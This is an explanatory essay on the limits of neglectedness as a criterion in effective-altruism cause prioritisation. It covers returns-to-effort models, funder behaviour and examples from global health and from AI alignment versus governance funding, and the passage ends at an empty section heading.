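# The limits of neglectedness as a guide to where extra effort does most good in young fields

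## What neglectedness measures and how it is used to compare problems

Neglectedness measures how little money or labour a problem now receives. It is one of three criteria, along with importance and tractability, for comparing causes as different as malaria, factory farming and the risks of advanced AI. The people who use it mostly belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They want to know the marginal value of work on a problem, meaning the good that the next person or dollar would do rather than the average one. They usually reason that the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities, so later arrivals achieve less. If two problems are otherwise alike, a newcomer should therefore do more good on the one with fewer people working on it. This inference is less reliable in a field only a few years old,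 which may lack the institutions and trained people that make a newcomer useful.

A donor or a graduate looking for a first job who wants to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe could choose between technical alignment and AI governance. Technical alignment is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what their developers intend and avoid catastrophic behaviour. It includes attempts to understand what happens inside a model (interpretability) and methods for monitoring and restraining systems that may not be trustworthy. AI governance is research, advocacy and public administration meant to shape the laws, institutions and company practices around advanced AI. A graduate working in governance might write policy papers at a think tank, draft bills for a congressional committee or help a government department run its export controls on chips. These examples come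 from *AI policy in the US government*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a 2025 review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the researcher and donor Michael Dickens decided to concentrate on policy advocacy over technical research "primarily because it's much more neglected". He added that he had made no serious attempt to estimate how much work went into each. Two months later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he again cited policy's neglectedness when he explained where his own money would go. In the previous year's post, *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he had relied more on tractability: he did not expect technical research to solve alignment in time, and he thought policy might work.

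### The three criteria

The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site, traces the three criteria to Holden Karnofsky, who developed them around 2013 at GiveWell Labs. That project later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. In 2014 Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, set them out as questions about political causes:

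- Importance: how much humanitarian benefit would a small, medium or large victory bring?
- Tractability: what are the prospects of a victory, and is the status quo too entrenched to shift?
- Crowdedness: how much of the existing advocacy work already pushes for similar goals, and where are the gaps?

Karnofsky looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did tolerably well on the other two, rather than multiplying the three together. He thought his team could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important one, and that from an unimportant one, but could say little more with confidence. He wrote that tractability cannot be fully assessed in isolation from crowdedness, because gaps in existing efforts are a reason to hope that a new entrant will change things. A policy area can also be crowded in one respect and empty in another, for example with a great deal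 of academic research but hardly any think-tank work.

Coefficient Giving still uses the same criteria to guide its choices, but it uses "neglected" in more than one sense. Its *Cause Selection* describes a preference, all else equal, for causes that get less attention from others, especially other major philanthropists. For biomedical research, its *Our Funding Criteria* often takes the word to mean that a disease attracts little funding relative to the ill health it causes. This second measure is reasonable, but it already divides funding by the size of the problem, so anyone who scores problems by it and then multiplies by importance counts that size twice.

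### The formula

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, gave the criteria a mathematical form in late 2014. Let W be the total work going into a problem and X the progress made on it, for instance the percentage of the problem solved so far. A graph of X against W is the problem's returns curve. Its slope, dX/dW, is the progress that the next unit of work brings. In the notation of MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, Cotton-Barratt split that slope in two:

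dX/dW = (dX / %dW) × (1/W)

Here %dW is the proportional increase in work, dW divided by W. The first factor is tractability: how much progress a given percentage increase in effort would bring. The second, 1/W, is neglectedness. To get from progress to value, one multiplies by importance, the good that comes from each further bit of progress. In words, the whole product is:

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person)

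"% of the problem solved" and "% more effort" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave the left-hand side. One more person is a 1% increase in a field of 100 people and a 0.1% increase in a field of 1,000.

In his talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called the factorisation "mathematically trivial", since he had only added terms that cancel out. He defended it by arguing that the separate pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the slope itself. He also preferred the word "uncrowdedness", because some people say "neglected" when they mean that an area ought to get more resources, whereas 1/W measures only how few people are looking at it. For the same reason, he distinguished how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how much good a little more spending would do now. Climate change could rank very high on the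 first and much lower on the second, because so much money already goes to it.

### Scoring problems

The best-known numerical version is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. A February 2017 revision replaced a qualitative score for solvability with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve (80,000 Hours, 2017).

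Each factor gets a score on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A problem with 100 full-time staff, or $10 million a year in direct spending, scores 8 for neglectedness. One with 1,000 staff or $100 million scores 6. (These scores appear in a column headed "Crowdedness Score", although a higher score means a less crowded problem.) A problem scores 8 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10%, and 4 if it would solve 1%.

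Suppose two problems are equally large and equally tractable. Solving either would cut the risk of human extinction by 1%, which earns 14 points for scale, and doubling the effort on either would solve 1% of it, which earns 4 points for tractability. A hundred people work on the first problem and 1,000 on the second, so the first gets 8 points for neglectedness and the second gets 6. The totals are 26 and 24.

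In the arithmetic behind the scores, 1,000 extra people would solve 1% of the second problem. Solving the whole problem would cut risk by 1%, so together they would cut it by 0.01%, or 0.00001% each. On the first problem, 100 extra people would achieve the same 0.01% cut, or 0.0001% each. The same ratio holds for the next person to join each field if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress however large the field has grown. Each newcomer to the smaller field then does ten times as much good. The current career guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, gives the rule of thumb that if one of two similar-sized problems gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder.

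80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems' totals differ by four points or more, and treats a difference of three or less as closer to a tie. If two problems differ only in headcount, a tenfold difference produces a gap of two points, and it takes a hundredfold difference to produce a gap of four. Most of the figures in Dickens imply gaps of three points or less. Jason Green-Lowe's estimate there, drawn from LinkedIn data, is that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates, a gap of about one point. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, puts funding for implementation (advocacy, legislative drafting and communication) at less than 10% of funding for technical and policy research together, a gap of two points or more.

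### Counting the effort

Counting W depends on several prior decisions, even though it looks like the one factor that anybody can simply count. 80,000 Hours usually includes only direct effort, by people who mean to solve the problem, and leaves out work that helps unintentionally, such as the general biomedical research that probably produces most progress against ageing. It accounts for this indirect work under solvability instead, because doubling the direct effort will achieve less where indirect work has already tried many of the promising approaches.

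The convention matters a good deal in AI. Dickens notes that AI companies invest significantly in safety research and also spend on policy, in his view mostly to oppose safety regulation. The research spending adds to W for technical alignment, but lobbying against regulation adds nothing to W for governance, which makes governance look more neglected. The comparison then reflects the strength of the opposition only if governance is given a lower tractability estimate.

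Neglectedness also depends on the period over which resources are counted. The 80,000 Hours scale uses annual spending and current staff. But a malaria net lasts about two years, while a malaria vaccine needs to be invented only once, and for one-off solutions like the vaccine, 80,000 Hours holds that all the resources spent over the history of the research should be counted. Two fields with the same staff today may therefore be at quite different points on their returns curves if one is forty years old and the other is four. Future effort matters too, but 80,000 Hours has no general method for scoring a problem that will soon attract many more people, beyond avoiding extreme scores and looking at where resources are heading.

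The score also depends on how the problem is defined. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as "combating malaria" does against "global health", so someone can raise the score of a favourite problem by defining it more narrowly. Dickens moves from AI safety to AI policy to policy advocacy, and W shrinks at each step. Narrowing the problem is legitimate as long as scale shrinks too, which is why 80,000 Hours insists on assessing scale and neglectedness for exactly the same problem.

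### From few people to high marginal value

The factorisation is true by definition for every returns curve with a slope, because it only multiplies and divides by W. A problem with few people working on it does not necessarily have a high marginal value, because the tractability term is measured at the current W and may change as W changes.

MacAskill and colleagues show this with two curves. Under logarithmic returns, X = a log W, tractability is the constant a, so the comparison depends only on 1/W, which favours the smaller field. Under linear returns, where every unit of work brings the same progress, tractability equals W and cancels 1/W, so the next person achieves the same in a field of any size. The contrast is sharper on a third curve, where progress grows with the square of effort. The table applies all three curves to fields of 100 and 1,000 people, with a, b and c as constants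 and natural logarithms.

| Returns curve | Tractability | Next person's progress, W = 100 | Next person's progress, W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: X = a log W | a | a/100 | a/1,000 |
| Linear: X = bW | bW | b | b |
| Increasing: X = cW² | 2cW² | 200c | 2,000c |

In the bottom row, a newcomer would achieve ten times as much in the larger field, even though 1/W is still ten times higher for the smaller one. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that a high 1/W is an intuitive reason for extra work only where returns diminish. They suggest replacing it with leverage, which compares progress at the current margin with the average over the whole problem.

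The worked example above assumed that the two problems were equally tractable, and when fields differ in size, most of the argument depends on that assumption. Someone who estimated separately what a doubling of effort would achieve in each field would get the right answer from the formula on any of the three curves. In practice, 80,000 Hours finds solvability the hardest factor to score because it means predicting the future, while existing staff and budgets can be counted. It is therefore tempting to count the people in each field, assume that tractability is about the same, and compare the fields by 1/W alone. This is especially tempting when choosing between governance and alignment, since both fields aim at much the same outcome and importance roughly cancels.

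80,000 Hours regards diminishing returns as the norm for whole problem areas, and logarithmic returns as the most likely form, but it allows that "increasing returns might hold at very small scales within problem areas". It is unsure even of this, because early work on an unexplored problem also provides information about whether the problem is worth pursuing. In its career guide, "very small" means fewer than about 100 people. Problems with so few people working on them score above 8 points for neglectedness on the scoring scale, so the most neglected problems fall in the range where the organisation is least sure that neglect is a good sign.

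80,000 Hours also cautions that a small field is a promising sign only when others have stayed away from it "for bad reasons". A bad reason is that other people place little value on those who would benefit, as 80,000 Hours believes they do with future generations. Someone who does care about them will find good opportunities that nobody has taken. By contrast, few institutes work on the underlying causes of ageing partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard, so the low W is itself some evidence of low tractability. This difficulty would remain even if returns diminished on every problem, because it concerns why some fields are small. Dickens considers objections to AI policy advocacy, including that meaningful regulation is politically out of reach and that advocacy can backfire, and finds neither of these decisive. But if other funders have stayed away because they accept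 these objections, part of the gap he found reflects a judgement about tractability, and a donor who treats that gap as a reason to give has to show that the judgement is wrong.

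## Why returns to effort are expected to diminish

Returns are usually expected to diminish because the first people to enter a field take the best opportunities. This holds almost by definition where people can rank the opportunities and are free to follow the ranking. However, it does not show how fast the value falls, and it does not obviously apply to research, where nobody knows in advance which projects will work. Cotton-Barratt addressed both questions in a series of posts from 2014 and 2015 for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group.

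### One problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work it will take to build an economical fusion reactor, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt started with one-off problems like this. He assumed that each has a fixed difficulty D, so that using D units of resources solves the problem completely and using less achieves nothing. A graph of success against resources would then be a single step at D. Because nobody knows D in advance, expected success rises gradually with resources instead.

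The shape of the curve depends on what one believes about D. Cotton-Barratt had in mind people so unsure that, for every X, they give no more than about a 30% chance to D lying between X and 10X. Their beliefs must spread widely over the orders of magnitude, and he approximated them as log-uniform, which means that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. He conceded that this is never exactly true, since a distribution cannot stay flat forever. It needs a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y. Between those limits,

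chance of success before reaching z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 100,000 person-years, and success is equally likely in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Each step then has a 25% chance of bringing success, and each doubling has about 7.5%. Going from 100 to 200 person-years adds the same chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with a tenth of the extra work. The chance that one further unit of work solves the problem is 1/(z ln(y/x)), where z is the work already done and x and y are the lower and upper ends of the range. Since ln(y/x) is constant, this chance is proportional to the neglectedness term, 1/W. After 100 person-years, the next one has about a 0.11% chance of success, and after 1,000 it has about 0.011%.

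Those estimates apply before the work begins. If people have already spent z without success, they know that D is larger than z, and the chance that the next unit succeeds rises to 1/(z(ln y − ln z)). In the example, it becomes 0.145% at 100 person-years and 0.022% at 1,000. The smaller effort's advantage therefore drops from ten times to just under seven, because the larger effort has ruled out more of the plausible range of difficulties. Cotton-Barratt compared this with a Pareto distribution, another common model of near-total ignorance. Under that model the chance is α/z, where the constant α describes how likely very high difficulties are, so the advantage stays at exactly ten times. He also noted that a Pareto distribution assumes the problem is solvable, while some real problems will turn out to be impossible.

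The formula applies only between x and y, which matters for the newest fields. Below x there is no chance of success, so in the example the first nine person-years could not solve the problem on their own. Cotton-Barratt gave the related case of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and one repetitive part that is certain to require 1,000 units. No total below 1,000 can succeed, and the plausible totals needed may cluster just above 1,000, in which case returns there are not even roughly logarithmic.

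### A field of many problems

Technical alignment and AI governance each contain many problems, and people can make progress on some while the rest stay unsolved. Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to areas like this, including research fields and lobbying for a range of related policies. He proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which returns in an area with many disparate problems tend to vary logarithmically with the resources invested, over a reasonable range. This claim is stronger than the one about a single problem because it concerns the progress people actually make, not just what they should expect beforehand.

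He set several conditions. The problems must be one-off and not too similar to one another. Their difficulties must spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. How hard a problem is must not correlate significantly with how much good comes from solving it. The largest benefit must not be much larger than the second largest.

Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 person-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. If people solve the easiest first, the first ten take about 10 person-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before but does about the same good, since difficulty and benefit are unrelated.

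If people knew how hard each problem was but not how valuable, they would start with the easiest. If they knew both, they would start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and if they knew neither, they might work on everything in parallel. Cotton-Barratt found roughly logarithmic returns in all three cases, although returns fell more slowly when problems were worked on in parallel. In a spreadsheet model of parallel work on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, raising total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the marginal return by only about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 such problems, the factor was 1.9. He was inclined to discount the difference, which arises because solving problems leaves fewer to divide the effort among, whereas people usually find more questions as a real field grows.

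The other conditions can fail too. If the easiest problems are also the most valuable, returns fall faster than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt recommended going back to the single-problem model if one discovery matters far more than all the others, which is what someone who thinks that alignment depends on one central insight believes. He also wrote that the approximation can break down "towards the beginning or end of a field". The argument relies on averaging over many problems, so it is less reliable for a field that has solved only three or four.

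*Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) adds data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research progress and experience curves, which relate the cost of making a product to the total amount already made. In his guide to the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt called the logarithmic form an often reasonable first approximation. But drug development and manufacturing are long-established industries, so their data are better evidence about the middle of a returns curve than about its first few years.

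### How much tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, we can put rough limits on how much problems differ in tractability. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) uses as its baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory do at least this well. For example, he thinks humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony with a thousand times the resources. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and people rarely find such a problem that is also large and neglected. Most problems worth considering therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline.

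This supports comparing fields by headcount when the gap between them is large. If two problems are equally important and one has a thousandth of the people, the next person does more good there even if it is a hundred times less tractable. The argument is weaker when the gap is small. Dickens's figures put AI policy advocacy behind research by a factor of three on one count and a little over ten on another. If tractability can vary a hundredfold, a difference in tractability could easily cancel either gap.

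Kwa listed exceptions. Some problems have linear returns, such as clearing a pile of rubbish from a backyard, where each truckload takes about the same effort. Others may be impossible in theory, or no one may have a plan for solving them, as with teleportation. When a commenter asked whether he was assuming his conclusion, Kwa replied that he was assuming tractability does not change much with neglectedness, which implies the conclusion. Another commenter suspected that problems look similar partly because people define them in ways that leave them mostly unsolved. For example, few people would call undernourishment 90% solved, although more than 90% of people are not undernourished.

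Another comment on Kwa's post described the logarithmic model as essentially an ignorance prior, a starting belief for someone who knows almost nothing about a problem. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent any time on a vaccine for it. On the logarithmic model, going from $1 million to $2 million should have been as promising as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. But it was obvious that $2 million would not pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, so the first doubling had almost no chance of solving the problem, while the second had a good chance. The vaccine effort is an example of Cotton-Barratt's task with a large predictable part. Early money can sometimes make up for this by prompting others to spend more later, but here much larger sums were obviously coming anyway.

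People choosing between alignment and governance rarely know this little. They may know what a research group costs to run, or how a bill becomes law, and each such fact is a reason to move away from the logarithmic default. One commenter assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for philanthropy and found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to spend the money, even though the cause would have scored very highly for neglectedness under the formula.

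### How steeply returns fall

Returns can diminish without being logarithmic. In a convenient family of curves, marginal value is proportional to W^(−η), where W is total effort and the exponent η (eta) sets how steeply marginal value falls. Economists call these returns isoelastic because a given percentage increase in effort always cuts marginal value by the same percentage. Returns are logarithmic when η = 1 and linear when η = 0.

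*Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (2021), by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used η = 0.375 for the opportunities that the charity evaluator GiveWell finds in global health. The table shows what different values of η imply.

| η | Returns | Effect of doubling W on marginal value | Marginal value in a field one-tenth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
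| 1 | Logarithmic | Falls by 50% | 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | Square root of effort | Falls by 29% | 3.2 times as high |
| 0.375 | Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell | Falls by 23% | 2.4 times as high |
| 0 | Linear | No change | The same |

If one field is a tenth the size of another and η is really 0.375, comparing them by 1/W overstates the smaller field's advantage about fourfold. Open Philanthropy expected η to be low for GiveWell because GiveWell's top charities mostly deliver commodities and can expand easily. Its prior for research and advocacy, which depend more on people, was that returns are closer to logarithmic. AI governance and technical alignment are both work of this second kind, so comparing by 1/W should be more accurate there than in global health, although this relies on Open Philanthropy's judgement and not on a measurement of η for either field.

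Suppose funders take the best opportunities first, and the amount they can spend at a cost-effectiveness of q or better is proportional to q^(−α). After they spend E, the best remaining opportunities have a cost-effectiveness proportional to E^(−1/α), so the exponent η is 1/α. With logarithmic returns, α is 1, and opportunities ten times as good can absorb a tenth as much money. With η = 0.375, α is about 2.7, and opportunities ten times as good can absorb only about 1/460 as much. Marginal value falls slowly in the second case because most of the money goes to opportunities that are nearly as good as one another. Guessing η for a young field therefore requires knowing how unequal its opportunities are, which can't be learned from a headcount.

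Any extremely good opportunity is also limited in how far it can scale. Open Philanthropy illustrated this with child deaths, of which there are about 5 million a year. At GiveWell's level of cost-effectiveness, preventing one death, or doing something as good, costs roughly $4,000 to $7,000, so preventing them all would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year if the cost per death stayed the same at any scale. If donors could spend more than $3 billion a year at ten times that cost-effectiveness, they would do as much good as by ending child mortality. Open Philanthropy did not consider the argument decisive, but took it as a sign that beating GiveWell by a wide margin would be hard at a very large scale.

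The same reasoning applies to AI risk, since the probability of a catastrophe cannot fall below zero. The returns curve must therefore flatten eventually, but this does not show that it is already flattening when a few hundred people work on a problem. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, is also consistent with that limit.

### Evidence from research and politics

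The economists' law of diminishing returns gives the heuristic less support than one might expect. The textbook version applies when a producer adds more of one input, such as labour, while others, such as land, stay fixed. A growing field, however, can add institutions and training programmes as it adds people. Brue (1993) traced the law's history and found that even the economists most responsible for it defined it loosely, that many of their supposed proofs were weak, and that they rarely offered empirical evidence.

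Studies of research productivity are more useful. J. W. Scannell reported for the OECD that the number of new drugs approved by the US regulator per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and has recovered modestly since. The physicist Claudius Gros looked at life expectancy and the reliability of weather forecasts, and argued that, at least in established fields, measurable results grow much more slowly than the resources committed to them.

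The best-known work of this kind, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), found that research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The chip example depends on counting doublings. A chip now holds about a million times as many transistors as it did then, so each researcher adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors a year. The returns to chip research look roughly logarithmic when measured in doublings but increase steeply when measured in transistors. A donor who wants to save lives cares how many lives the next dollar saves, not the percentage by which it raises the total so far. If progress on a problem is more like adding transistors than doubling their number, Bloom and colleagues' result is no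 reason to expect diminishing returns on it. The drug figures avoid this objection because they count drugs, but the amount of health a drug provides also varies. Scannell links the recent rise in approvals to a fall in the number of eligible patients per drug. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, describes many such difficulties in choosing what to count, both for inputs, such as dollars or researchers, and for outputs, such as patents or economy-wide productivity.

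The most relevant evidence on young fields is about the nineteenth century. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested a version of the logarithmic law that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed in 1978. Publication data on mathematics and physics fitted the law except in the disciplines' early phases, where a square-root law seemed to work better. If progress in a young field grows with the square root of effort, returns still diminish, but η is 0.5 and a field one-tenth the size offers about three times the marginal value, instead of ten times under the logarithmic law. Here too, the results depended on how output was measured, since counts of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or increasing returns. Two disciplines are a small sample, and both began when there were far fewer scientists,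 so the exponent of 0.5 is a rough guide at best.

People who defend the heuristic for political work sometimes cite research on lobbying and campaign finance, but this research does not establish that returns diminish. Lobbying appears to be more effective on issues that get little public attention, and campaign spending seems to affect primaries and local races more than general elections. Both findings compare one issue or race with another, whereas diminishing returns for an advocacy donor would mean that the second dollar spent on a particular bill achieves less than the first.

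### What the first efforts teach

Early work can also be valuable for what it teaches other people, even if it makes no direct progress. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an unexplored area would let donors do three times as much good per dollar as they do now, and that a $1 million pilot would show whether it does. If it does, donors will move $20 million into the area and gain the equivalent of an extra $40 million of their usual giving. Otherwise, they will leave their money where it is. On average, the information is worth $4 million, four times what the pilot costs.

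People would learn much less from a second pilot than from the first, and by the time a thousand people work in an area, they probably know whether it is promising. The value of information therefore falls quickly as a field grows, which strengthens the case for working in fields that few people have entered. It is even some reason to enter a field that others have avoided because they think it intractable, if they have not tested that belief.

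The pilot is a poor use of money if only $2 million would follow good news, because the information is then worth just $400,000, or if a fair test costs $10 million instead of $1 million. Some early work also teaches very little. On a problem that might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years, Cotton-Barratt's model implies that 100 person-years without success rule out only a quarter of the initial probability. Researchers can often learn more than this from partial results, but an advocacy group whose first bill fails may learn little unless it can tell whether legislators have become more sympathetic.

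## Why a crowded area can still offer the best next contribution

Comparing fields by 1/W can mislead a donor even if returns diminish on every problem, because other funders can also see which problems are large and solvable. If they fund accordingly, most of the money goes to the best problems, and the fields that stay small often do so because their problems are less important or harder to solve.

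### When other funders are well informed

Suppose every problem has logarithmic returns, so that spending W on a problem does S ln W of good. S combines importance and tractability, and measures how much good a given percentage increase in spending does. The next dollar does S/W of good. Funders who know S for every problem and want to do as much good as possible will move money from problems with low S/W to problems with high S/W until S/W is the same everywhere. W is then proportional to S. The table shows the result for three problems that share $100 million.

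| Problem | S | Spending, W ($ million) | Neglectedness, 1/W | Good done by the next $1 million, S/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 0.017 | 0.1 |

Problem A is six times as neglected as problem C, but a new donor does the same amount of good on either.

On a purely logarithmic curve the first dollar is infinitely valuable, so these funders would give something to every problem. If spending W million dollars instead does S ln(1 + W) units of good, the first dollar has a finite value and some problems get nothing. A fourth problem with S = 0.05 would do at most 0.05 units of good with its first $1 million, about half of what the same money does on A, B or C, so informed funders would give it nothing. Once we include problems like this one, the most neglected problems are the worst places to give.

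No real group of funders is as well informed or as consistent as the model assumes. The model is closest to reality when a donor chooses among options that like-minded people have already compared, such as GiveWell's recommended charities. The situation is similar for a donor who shares the values of the large AI safety grantmakers and is choosing between alignment and governance, at least with respect to those grantmakers' own money.

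### Caring more than other funders do

Funders often disagree about what matters. Suppose other funders give a problem a weight of v, and our donor gives it a weight of 1. The other funders will move money until vS/W is the same for every problem, so the next dollar does good in proportion to 1/v, by the donor's values. If the others care a tenth as much as the donor about one problem and agree with the donor about the rest, the donor's next dollar does ten times as much good on that problem as on any other.

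The researcher Paul Christiano made this argument using prices in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). He concluded that someone who cares K times as much as society does about an outcome should expect to do about K times as much good by paying for it, all else equal. Suppose a donor cares ten times as much as society does about animal suffering, and $1,000 buys either ten units of reduced suffering or a basket of other goods. Society funds both, so it must value them about equally. The donor would accept one unit in place of the basket, but can buy ten for the same money.

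This result does not depend on how steeply returns fall, which makes it more reliable than a comparison of budgets. With square-root returns, for example, funders who give a problem a tenth of the weight give it a hundredth of the money. The donor's next dollar still does ten times as much good there, though a donor comparing 1/W would estimate a hundred times.

But K is easy to overestimate. Christiano explained that the right comparison is with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about the problem but still finds it worth paying for. A donor may care a thousand times as much about AI catastrophes as the average taxpayer does, but if the people who already fund the work care about as much as the donor, K is close to 1. The argument also covers only opportunities that other people almost fund. An opportunity that society has never seriously considered is not guaranteed to be any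 good.

Regulation is a harder case. If most people think a rule's benefits barely exceed its costs, they will accept the rule but not campaign for it. A donor who puts more weight on the benefits would then seem to get an infinite return from campaigning. Christiano thought the model fails here, because other people who share the donor's values are probably campaigning already. He still expected the opportunity to be at least as good as the factor of K implies, but could not tell whether it was radically better. Some rules on advanced AI may fit this pattern.

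*Everything is neglected*, a post on the EA Forum, turns the same idea into a rule of thumb, which is to look at the group on the edge of your own moral concern. Someone who cares about people abroad as well as at home will usually find that people abroad get less help, and someone who also cares about animals will find that unpopular animals such as shrimp get the least. Few other donors care about these groups, so v is low for them.

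### Why the reason for neglect matters more than the amount

A field can be small because S is low or because v is low, but only a low v makes it a good place for the next dollar. A headcount doesn't show which is the cause, so it helps to ask why people have stayed away.

The 80,000 Hours career guide gives the example of neglected tropical diseases, which include parasitic worm infections. They affect about a billion people and are far easier to treat than cancer, but they get little attention because they rarely affect the rich. This kind of neglect is promising because patients' wealth has no bearing on how well the treatment works. Donors also respond strongly to individual victims. When a baby called Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, people gave more than $700,000. The guide expects a weak response to abstract or distant problems, and to unprecedented disasters, which people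 rarely prepare for.

80,000 Hours also suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good are likely to solve the problem anyway. For research, it suggests asking whether a topic is new or falls between two disciplines, since academics tend to neglect such topics. AI companies, for example, probably pay for some alignment research because it makes their products more useful, but they have no such motive to pay for advocacy of stricter rules. A funding gap that arises this way is good evidence that opportunities remain in advocacy.

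Defenders of the heuristic can reply that they never use neglectedness alone. They compare problems that score equally on importance and tractability, then favor the smaller field by the full difference in neglectedness. This reply holds if other funders know no more than the person scoring the problems. If they know more, their giving one problem ten times as much money is evidence that S is higher there than the scores suggest.

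A simple model shows how much this matters. Take two problems that a donor rates equally, and consider the variation in funding that the donor's ratings do not explain. Let β be the share of it that reflects real differences in S, which other funders can see and the donor cannot. The rest comes from their values, from fashion and from mistakes. If both parts follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, then:

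advantage of the smaller field = (ratio of the two budgets)^(1 − β)

When β is 0, a tenfold gap in funding gives a tenfold advantage. The advantage falls to 3.2 times when β is 0.5 and 1.3 times when β is 0.9, and it disappears when β is 1. The smaller, threefold gap between researchers and advocates in AI governance would give an advantage of only 1.7 times if β were 0.5.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft posted in October 2025, accepts that the three factors are not independent but calls the effect a bit overblown. That is right if β is close to zero, which is more plausible in young fields than in old ones. Many analysts have studied any widely traded company, so a low share price reflects a lot of expert judgement. A new charity, however, may have approached only three or four funders, and a donor who investigates it carefully may know as much about it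 as anyone. Climate change and nuclear security have had decades of attention from governments and universities, so differences in funding there are more likely to reflect something a newcomer has missed. Grantmakers could make β easier to judge by publishing lists of what they considered and rejected, as GiveWell does for charities. Donors could then tell whether experts had left a gap on purpose or nobody had noticed it.

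### Strong opportunities within global health

Global health is one of the most crowded areas a donor could choose. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion is spent on it each year, compared with less than $100 million on ending factory farming, which makes factory farming more than a thousand times as neglected. But the global health total covers programmes that differ enormously in how much good the next dollar does.

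The heuristic works well for childhood vaccination. In the 2000s, according to 80,000 Hours, expanding coverage in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Organisations such as Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities. Gavi says it helps vaccinate more than half of the world's children (*Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation*). In 2025, 90% of infants received at least one dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, and 85% received all three, according to WHO's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). An individual donor now has no obvious way to save lives through vaccination at the old price.

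A donor can still save a life for around $3,000 through the cheapest programmes, such as those that supply antimalarial medicine. That is ten times what it used to cost through vaccination, as we would expect from diminishing returns, but it may still compare well with what the donor could achieve in a field with no proven programmes.

Some gaps also remain inside the best-covered programmes. About 13.5 million children received no vaccine in their first year in 2025, and the UN blamed funding cuts, conflict and misinformation for widening the gaps in coverage (The Straits Times, *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system*, 2026). More money could reverse a funding cut, but it will do less for a child whose district is a war zone. A donor therefore needs to know why particular children are missing out, which the national coverage rate does not show.

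Other problems in global health have always received little attention. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, gave the example of lead exposure, which widely harms health and incomes, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Public and philanthropic funders have spent relatively little on it, and early evidence suggested that some interventions are tractable where exposure is high. Open Philanthropy began supporting work on lead through GiveWell before finishing its own cost-benefit analysis.

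Crowding can even help a newcomer. A commenter on *Everything is neglected* argued that GiveWell could achieve so much only because others had already researched global health vigorously. Nobody had systematically used those results to advise individual donors, so a small team could add a great deal by doing so. In a field without research, the same team would have had little to compare.

### How the boundaries of a problem change its score

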